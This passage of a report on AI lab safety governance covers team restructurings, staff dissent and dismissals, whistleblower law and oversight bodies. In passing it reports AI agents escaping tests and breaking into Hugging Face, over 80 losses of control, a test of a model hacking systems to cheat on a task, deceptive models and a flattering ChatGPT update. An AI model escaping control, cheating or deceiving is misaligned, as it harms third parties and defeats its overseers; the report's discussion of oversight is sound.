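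The two sides agree that each type of risk has its own lead, that testing for catastrophic risks continues, and that Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. The company's reasons are also unclear. The Financial Times described the change as part of "streamlining" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Engadget's original article called it a staff cut, but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. CTech reported that OpenAI had presented the change as a way to integrate safety more deeply into development, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had defended it. If OpenAI changed how the team works without abolishing it, the company could consistently defend the change and deny that the team has gone.

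OpenAI has not published the team's size or budget before and after July. It told the press that Jain was in charge but did not name a new head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, then three months old, lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. If the post is empty, safety staff cannot use one of the few powers they have in writing.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model suggests that the work survived. The company tightened its controls on Astra about a week after the reported closure, and in September it published a test of whether the model would hack surrounding systems to cheat on a task. Designing that test takes knowledge of both hacking and alignment, so specialists in the two were presumably still working together. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and the Hugging Face break-in had made hacking the risk OpenAI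 was watching most closely.

### What specialists gain inside a product team

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each argued in some form for embedding responsible AI specialists in other teams, and much of the interview research supports this. A specialist who sits with the product team hears about plans early and already has the access that central staff must ask for.

Embedded specialists also learn which fixes are easy to make. Suppose a central reviewer recommends that an image tool refuse all requests naming a living artist. An engineer on the product team may know that this would block thousands of people who share a name with an artist, and that it would be easier to weaken the model's ability to copy a style. The central reviewer might learn this much later or not at all.

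A central team can also survive but be irrelevant. Its staff may write excellent principles that designers don't know how to use, a gap that Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tried to fill. If only a small group is responsible for preventing harm, everyone else may feel free to ignore the problem.

### What a company loses without a central team

Embedded specialists report to the people whose work they check. The manager who wants to launch on time also writes the specialist's performance review. When the schedule slips, even a fair-minded manager will be tempted to move the specialist onto more urgent work, and there may be no one else to object.

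aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, where Jain's line runs through Glaese to Chen. OpenAI's specialists are therefore independent of the product teams, at least on paper, but not of research.

Companies also lose the ability to compare cases. Google's review committee stopped all its lending deals at once after seeing four similar proposals. Four specialists in separate sales teams would each have seen only one, and some would probably have let it through.

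Risks can also combine in ways that no single specialist sees. For example, the cyber lead might find that a model can break into weak networks but gives up after an hour. The self-improvement lead might find that the same model can now work for three days without help, but have no reason to test it on hacking. Each reports a moderate result, but together the findings suggest that the model could keep attacking a network for three days. Somebody has to read both reports and have the time to order a new test. At OpenAI that could be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, so the company doesn't necessarily need a separate Preparedness team for this, but it does need to make it part of someone's job.

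Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by seating specialists with a product team while a safety executive outside that team decides their pay and promotion. The specialists would still feel social pressure from colleagues they like and see every day, but their manager would no longer be responsible for meeting a launch date.

### Four checks on a company's explanation

When a company says "We are integrating the work," it may be improving the work or politely ending a team. The change is more likely to be a real improvement if the company keeps the staff and budget, names a person responsible for the work, lets specialists take disagreements to someone outside the product line, and continues to publish what they find.

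| Case | Staff and budget | Named owner | Route outside the product line | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Team gone; wider responsible AI staff grew; budget not public | Office of Responsible AI | Yes, through sensitive-use reports | Continued |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Staff moved; numbers and budget not public | Not public | Not public | Continued, mostly on other risks |
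| Google, Responsible Innovation | No layoffs; budget not public | Unclear at the time | Yes, staff stayed in global affairs | Continued |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Staff left, by a former researcher's account; budget not public | John Schulman, for about three months | Not public | Continued |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | All seven moved; budget not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
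| OpenAI, Preparedness | Not public | Saachi Jain | Safety Advisory Group and board committee | Continued |

Too little is public about Meta's 2022 team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team to fill in a table row for either. Budgets are missing for every team. This is a serious gap because a specialist who keeps their job but loses the computing power for experiments can't do the same work.

Microsoft comes out best. In May 2023, two months after the layoffs, it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, but only 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Microsoft then reported that the group grew to more than 400 in the second half of that year. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half of the group now worked on responsible AI full time,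 and that the new members included existing employees. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, its full-time staff grew by more than 70, about ten times the number it had laid off from Ethics and Society.

Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) was more critical. It assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time staff, about 4% of an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees. Nobody knows what the right share would be. The more useful objection is that the total can grow while a particular skill disappears. Microsoft could have hired 70 people to write documentation and still have had nobody to explain to a designer what a principle meant for a new product.

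Naming an owner for the work offers less protection than it seems to, because owners at OpenAI have not stayed long. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research when Superalignment ended in May 2024 and left for Anthropic that August. Achiam announced his departure about five months after Platformer reported that he had become chief futurist. Scandinaro led Preparedness from February to July. A new owner needs time to learn what the last one promised, and executives may not feel bound by an understanding with someone who has left. Jain has an advantage because she led safety teams at OpenAI before her promotion.

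Whether staff can raise concerns outside the product line is the hardest check to apply from public information, and probably the most important. Microsoft's product teams must report sensitive uses to a central office regardless of where their ethics specialists work. Google seems to have kept some kind of route too. WIRED reported in early 2024 that Google would not give details of how the work would continue, but two years later Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review. Somebody was still reviewing projects, and leadership was apparently still listening, at least in that case. Meta said that its redistributed staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, but it did not say whom they could go to if a product manager ignored them.

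Publication is easy to check but a poor guide on its own. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial new work, an alliance with 18 universities to test its systems for weaknesses. Meta published a safety framework in 2025, but it covered weapons and cyberattacks, while the Responsible AI team had worked on issues such as fairness. OpenAI's *Safety* news page had new entries into November 2026, including one on a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but it also listed a product launch, GPT-6 Cyber. Google released its next annual report on responsible AI in February 2025, in the same announcement that introduced AI Principles without the ban on weapons.

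## What happens to staff who dissent, resign or go public

A researcher who thinks a launch is reckless can argue against it inside the company or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse.

Managers are more likely to take a complaint seriously when the person making it could easily leave and the company would miss them. They can safely ignore it if leaving would cost the researcher most of their savings. A researcher who would lose nothing by leaving may go without arguing at all. A company that punishes complaints makes leaving more attractive, and its critics may end up talking to reporters instead of managers.

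Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Some of them gain little by leaving because they still live with the consequences of the organisation's failures. A parent who moves a child out of a failing school still lives among its former pupils, and a researcher who quits a lab over catastrophic risk still faces that risk. This gives them good reason to stay and argue, but dissenters who stay can end up being ignored. Hirschman drew on accounts of US officials who had doubted the Vietnam War. Colleagues gave the doubter the role of official dissenter, listened politely, and discounted his views as predictable.

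### The language model paper at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they and researchers at the University of Washington wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. It covered the energy used in training, the prejudices that models pick up from web text, and readers' tendency to assume that a model understands what it writes because the writing is fluent. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it.

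Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons. He said the team had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed colleagues, urging them to stop working on diversity programmes that leadership ignored. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of the email were unacceptable from a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

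More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but he did not say the decision was wrong. Mitchell then used a script to search her work account for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The same day, it told staff it would handle departures differently and tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals.

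The dispute made the paper famous, and Google changed some procedures. But the ethical AI team lost both its leaders.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with leadership about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". Ilya Sutskever, his co-leader, left the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build powerful AI that was safe and beneficial.

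Within days, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents that contained the terms and were signed by executives, including Altman. He may have signed without reading closely. People who believed the threat would still have kept quiet, even though OpenAI never carried it out. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI began releasing former staff from the promise.

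In June 2024, a group of insiders published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The group asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open debate, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

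Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details about what their employers had done wrong. The complaint was fair, but the signatories had a partial excuse. OpenAI had released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, but not from their promise to keep its secrets. They could now say that leadership was reckless, but might still break a contract by giving the facts needed to check this. This probably explains why so many resignation letters from AI labs are alarming and vague.

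### February 2026

Several people left OpenAI and Anthropic in quick succession in early 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. She saw "a potential for manipulating users", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell from public information which account is true.

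Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned that month. In his resignation letter, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no example of a decision he thought wrong. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been in charge of its wider safeguards.

Hitzig objected to a particular product plan, which OpenAI could defend or change. Sharma's letter gave Anthropic nothing specific to answer.

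### Jacob Coxon goes public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had trained models, so he did not belong to a responsible AI team. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. That made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

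Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counts 169 million views of the first post after five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. paddo attributes the post's reach to the response from people who still worked at the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

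This explanation is plausible because a company can discount what one departing employee says more easily than what the head of its own alignment research says. Sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had an interview ready 18 minutes before the first post. Coxon had clearly planned the publicity, but that doesn't affect whether he or Hubinger was right.

Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Dario Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, according to paddo. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported that he had called for slower development a day earlier. Coxon had suggested that governments might need to temporarily ban improvements in model capabilities, but Amodei wanted to control the pace without halting training, and Anthropic continued development.

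Politicians also reacted. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported calls in Washington for new rules, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the posts with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. But Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Coxon probably sped up a debate that the Hugging Face break-in had started.

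On 5 October he testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering ten AI bills. He told members that AI now wrote most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. Kokotajlo and Turner testified by video under subpoena, which can help former employees because a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering. Kokotajlo said the labs were getting worse at spotting misaligned AI, and that current fixes might prove to be "duct tape that will fall off later" (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

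OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff to answer. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI would not estimate the probability of the worst case, saying a 1% chance of catastrophe was as unacceptable as a 20% chance. She said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's own framework, which lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains.

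### David Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI. He resigned, and The Atlantic published his essay on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarises the essay, in which he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

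Robinson mainly argued that a company that learns by trial and error is bound to fail periodically, because it finds problems by having them. This was tolerable when ChatGPT became too flattering, since OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. It would be far worse if autonomous agents locked hospitals out of their own computers, as a ransomware gang might, because patients would suffer before engineers could fix anything. He did not think new laws alone would solve this, and he looked to nuclear power plants for a model.

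OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't answer Robinson, because a company can improve its practices after every failure and still be learning by trial and error. OpenAI could have made a better case by pointing to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled a few days earlier after poor test results, before any customer had used it. Testing lets a company make mistakes where they do little damage. But Robinson could answer that the Hugging Face agents had escaped from a test.

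### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

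OpenAI told reporters that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After the researchers published a letter on 8 October, the company added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe any single violation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

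Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, where they addressed the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups.

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In the letter, the three say that policies for the investigation were still being developed while it was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them.
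- Balesni had been trying to get several labs to promise to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check their written reasoning. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its "near-term interests".
- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, the IT department failed to remove it, and she opened a sensitive message by accident because both inboxes appeared together. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

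They also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, and said rumours about a memo to the board concerned something OpenAI had never raised with them.

Employers often say little about individual dismissals because of privacy and possible lawsuits, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that its case is weak. Its explanation and the researchers' could both be largely true. Korbak and colleagues say they acted within "the working norms of the time", which leaves open whether they broke a written rule. If OpenAI's written policy was stricter than its daily practice, staff could follow normal practice for months and still give the company grounds to fire them. This would be another case of decoupling, and here it would hurt employees, because leadership could choose when to enforce the policy and against whom. The dates and text of the information policy would help settle the matter, but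 OpenAI has not published them.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. That June, thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that this was common practice. OpenAI said it had not dismissed him over the security concerns he had raised with the board. Two and a half years later, staff still could not tell how much they were allowed to share with outside experts.

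In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the outside assessors OpenAI announced in November. Altman had already promised this kind of access in September, so at most the letter made the promise harder to drop.

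They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the three have an interest in saying it. But the people who told Axios in November about fears inside the labs did stay anonymous. Companies that make open disagreement dangerous should expect more leaks.

### What leaving achieves

The end of OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest policy change to follow a resignation. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign gave reporters a named person who had made a sacrifice, and leaked documents proved the rest of the story. The change also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a clause it said it had never used, kept its products and launch dates, and removed something that might have put off recruits. Google also gave up little when it introduced new procedures after Gebru's departure. None of the resignations described here, including those over Google's military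 work, clearly stopped a launch or a contract.

People who leave can still influence a company through lawmakers. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, about his AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the two told Wiener that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith", Fortune reported. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later with protection for whistleblowers.

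When an employee resigns, the people still arguing inside the company lose an ally. Someone else now writes OpenAI's launch reports in Robinson's place, perhaps someone less worried. Whether the publicity is worth that loss depends on how often the employee was getting tests added or launch dates moved. One whom executives have learned to discount gives up very little by resigning. An employee can also resign only once, and their knowledge of the company starts to go out of date after the first week of headlines.

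### What whistleblower law protects

American whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower law, for instance, covers employees who tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe breaks a law or regulation. The "right to warn" signatories complained that such laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

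SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law itself or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Reports of such a danger are protected even if the company has done nothing illegal. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but does not have to be right. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

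The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The danger they report must meet a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Based on the law's wording, some typical reports would be treated as follows.

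| What the employee reports | To whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's safeguards fail to stop it helping someone build a biological weapon | Attorney general | Yes |
| The same failure | A newspaper | No |
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Attorney general | Yes, because breaking the framework breaks the law |
| Testers had one week, which the framework allows | Attorney general | Only with reasonable grounds to see a specific, catastrophic danger |
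| Advertisements in a chatbot manipulate users | Attorney general | Probably not |
| Labs are racing towards AI that nobody can control | The public, on X | No |

Coxon would probably have failed to meet three of SB 53's requirements, since he trained models, spoke to the public, and described a general danger. Korbak's job very likely qualified him for protection, but the law would not cover what he told METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It would help him more if he could show that reporting a danger to his managers contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

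British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, is broader in one respect because it sets no minimum number of deaths. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting the danger is in the public interest. Stricter conditions apply if they go to the press.

Staff who object to a lawful decision they consider reckless can fall outside every whistleblower protection. A launch after a week of tests, a contract with weak limits, or a plan to build more capable models as fast as rivals do may break no rule and pose no danger specific enough to report. Financial rewards would not close this gap either. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, said whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). One proposal before the council would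 give them part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, but there would be no fine to share if the company's decision was lawful.

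## What gives a team influence that lasts

Leadership granted most of the powers that responsible AI teams have had, and later took many of them back. Google deleted its ban on weapons work, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised. A power should last longer if executives need a court, a nonprofit board or a regulator to agree before they can remove it. Banks, privacy offices and nuclear plants have tried such arrangements for decades, and researchers have studied how well some of them worked.

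### What the law makes a lab do

Besides protecting whistleblowers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors and the internal governance that ensures staff follow the framework.

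This gives a reviewer a stronger argument. Suppose a lab's framework says that experts must try to break a model's safeguards before release, and leadership wants to skip this step to match a rival's launch. Before 2026 the reviewer could only call that unwise, but now the reviewer can say it would break the law. The company must publish a report with each new model on how it followed its framework, so it would have to admit that it skipped the step or risk a second violation by making a misleading statement. The general counsel therefore has a reason to take the reviewer's side.

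But the company writes its own framework, and SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law foundational but limited. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise is therefore binding only until the company changes it, and a cautious lawyer may advise making fewer promises. OpenAI already keeps its more ambitious commitments out of its legal framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

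SB 53 would have given Alex Turner little help at Google. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as voluntary. The code covers more of a company's internal organization than SB 53 does. Signatories agree to name who oversees each kind of risk work and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to let employees challenge decisions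 about risk.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Resources for safety staff | No requirement | Must be adequate, for signatories of the code |
| Outside testing | Company describes its approach and discloses how far outsiders took part | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
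| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A team in Superalignment's position could argue for chips by citing the code's rule on adequate resources. "Adequate" is vague, but a company would find it easier to defend an allocation as adequate before a regulator than to defend an unexplained refusal. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls in August 2026.

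So far, the evidence that either law works is mostly documents. OpenAI wrote a new framework because of the laws, but there is no public case of a lab delaying a release because a reviewer cited one. Both laws are too new for the lack of a case to mean much. SB 53 also defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, so a model trained more efficiently can fall outside the law however dangerous it is. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

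### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

OpenAI's nonprofit board set out the authority of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to promise that the committee would keep its powers. They could ask for this because OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so it needed both states not to object to the change.

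The agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, outside the company it oversees. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes matching commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

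On paper, that last rule bars directors from making the most common argument for hurrying, that a four-week delay will lose the lab too many customers. They can still argue that a less careful lab will take the lead, because that is an argument about the mission.

These powers are harder to remove than Google's list of banned applications was. OpenAI must warn the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, a court in San Francisco can hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The group Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan. The statement still argues that the new structure contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose.

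The committee's independence has limits, though. Delaware asked for only two directors, including Kolter, who serve the nonprofit alone, so most directors can sit on both boards. The California agreement also doesn't give safety staff a direct way to contact the committee. Kolter sees what the company's board sees, so if an executive tones down a warning before it reaches the board, he may never read the original.

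A little-noticed clause requires the company to lend the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could probably use this clause to commission its own tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows of a release that the committee has stopped. The most likely candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to hold it back to OpenAI, not specifically to the committee. Legal authority may also not be enough. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days. Halting one model is a much smaller step, and staff would be less likely to revolt over it, but it would still severely test the committee's authority if employees'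 shares fell as a result.

### Evaluators who work for someone else

Outside evaluators help internal reviewers by providing an independent check on managers. If a manager softens a risk assessment, as reviewers say happened with Google's Bard, an evaluator who has seen the same results can notice the change, and the evaluator's career doesn't depend on that manager.

Evaluators need good access to be useful. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems. Those who can inspect the model's internal workings, adjust it, and read documents about how the company built it can run much stronger tests.

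The lab usually controls this access and can withdraw it. It also employs the people who deal with the evaluators, so OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR, is worrying even if the company had a good reason for it.

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut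 their pollution.

Measuring smoke is much simpler than deciding whether a model is deceptive, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Even so, the experiment is a strong argument against letting labs pick their own evaluators. OpenAI's embedded assessors have an agreement with OpenAI, and no regulator assigned them. Anthropic has gone a little further by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve who carries it out.

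### California takes OpenAI to court

Liability changes decisions by making it expensive to ignore a warning. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed signs weeks earlier that agents had escaped.

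Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company spokesman's reply that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

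The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance, two broad, older areas of law. This makes sense because SB 53 fits the attack poorly. It counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if that loss causes death or injury, though a separate category covers some models that deceive their developer.

The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. The bigger threats to OpenAI are the state's requests for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change the company's practices. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test, a safety engineer who found an unmonitored one could tell leadership that the company was breaching a court order, and few executives would overrule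 the engineer.

Lawsuits also give managers a reason to answer emailed warnings, because an email they ignore can become evidence months later. But companies may respond by discouraging such emails. A lawyer might tell staff to raise concerns by phone, or route every risk assessment through the legal department to keep it confidential. The internal record would then get worse when reviewers most needed it.

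The suit also raises doubts about the 2025 agreement. OpenAI had promised regular meetings with the attorney general and timely information about its operations. A year later, the complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas mostly with already public material. One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety.

### Risk officers at banks

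Banks have employed people to restrain profitable colleagues for much longer than AI labs, and the financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed which banks had taken too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used the crisis to study more than 70 large American bank holding companies. They built an index of how powerful and independent each bank's risk managers were. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included a director with banking experience.

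Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and shares performed better. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next.

Reporting lines also seem to matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, covered 372 American banks, with details of the risk officers at only some of them. In the crisis, share prices and return on equity fell significantly less at banks where the risk officer reported directly to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference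 or were associated with worse results.

Neither study was an experiment. A bank may hire a strong risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case it would have done well without one. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by following the same banks over time, but no statistical method removes the doubt completely.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks and found that after banks appointed a chief risk officer, they tended to use more of the new and risky derivatives that the officer was meant to control. The researchers suggest that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

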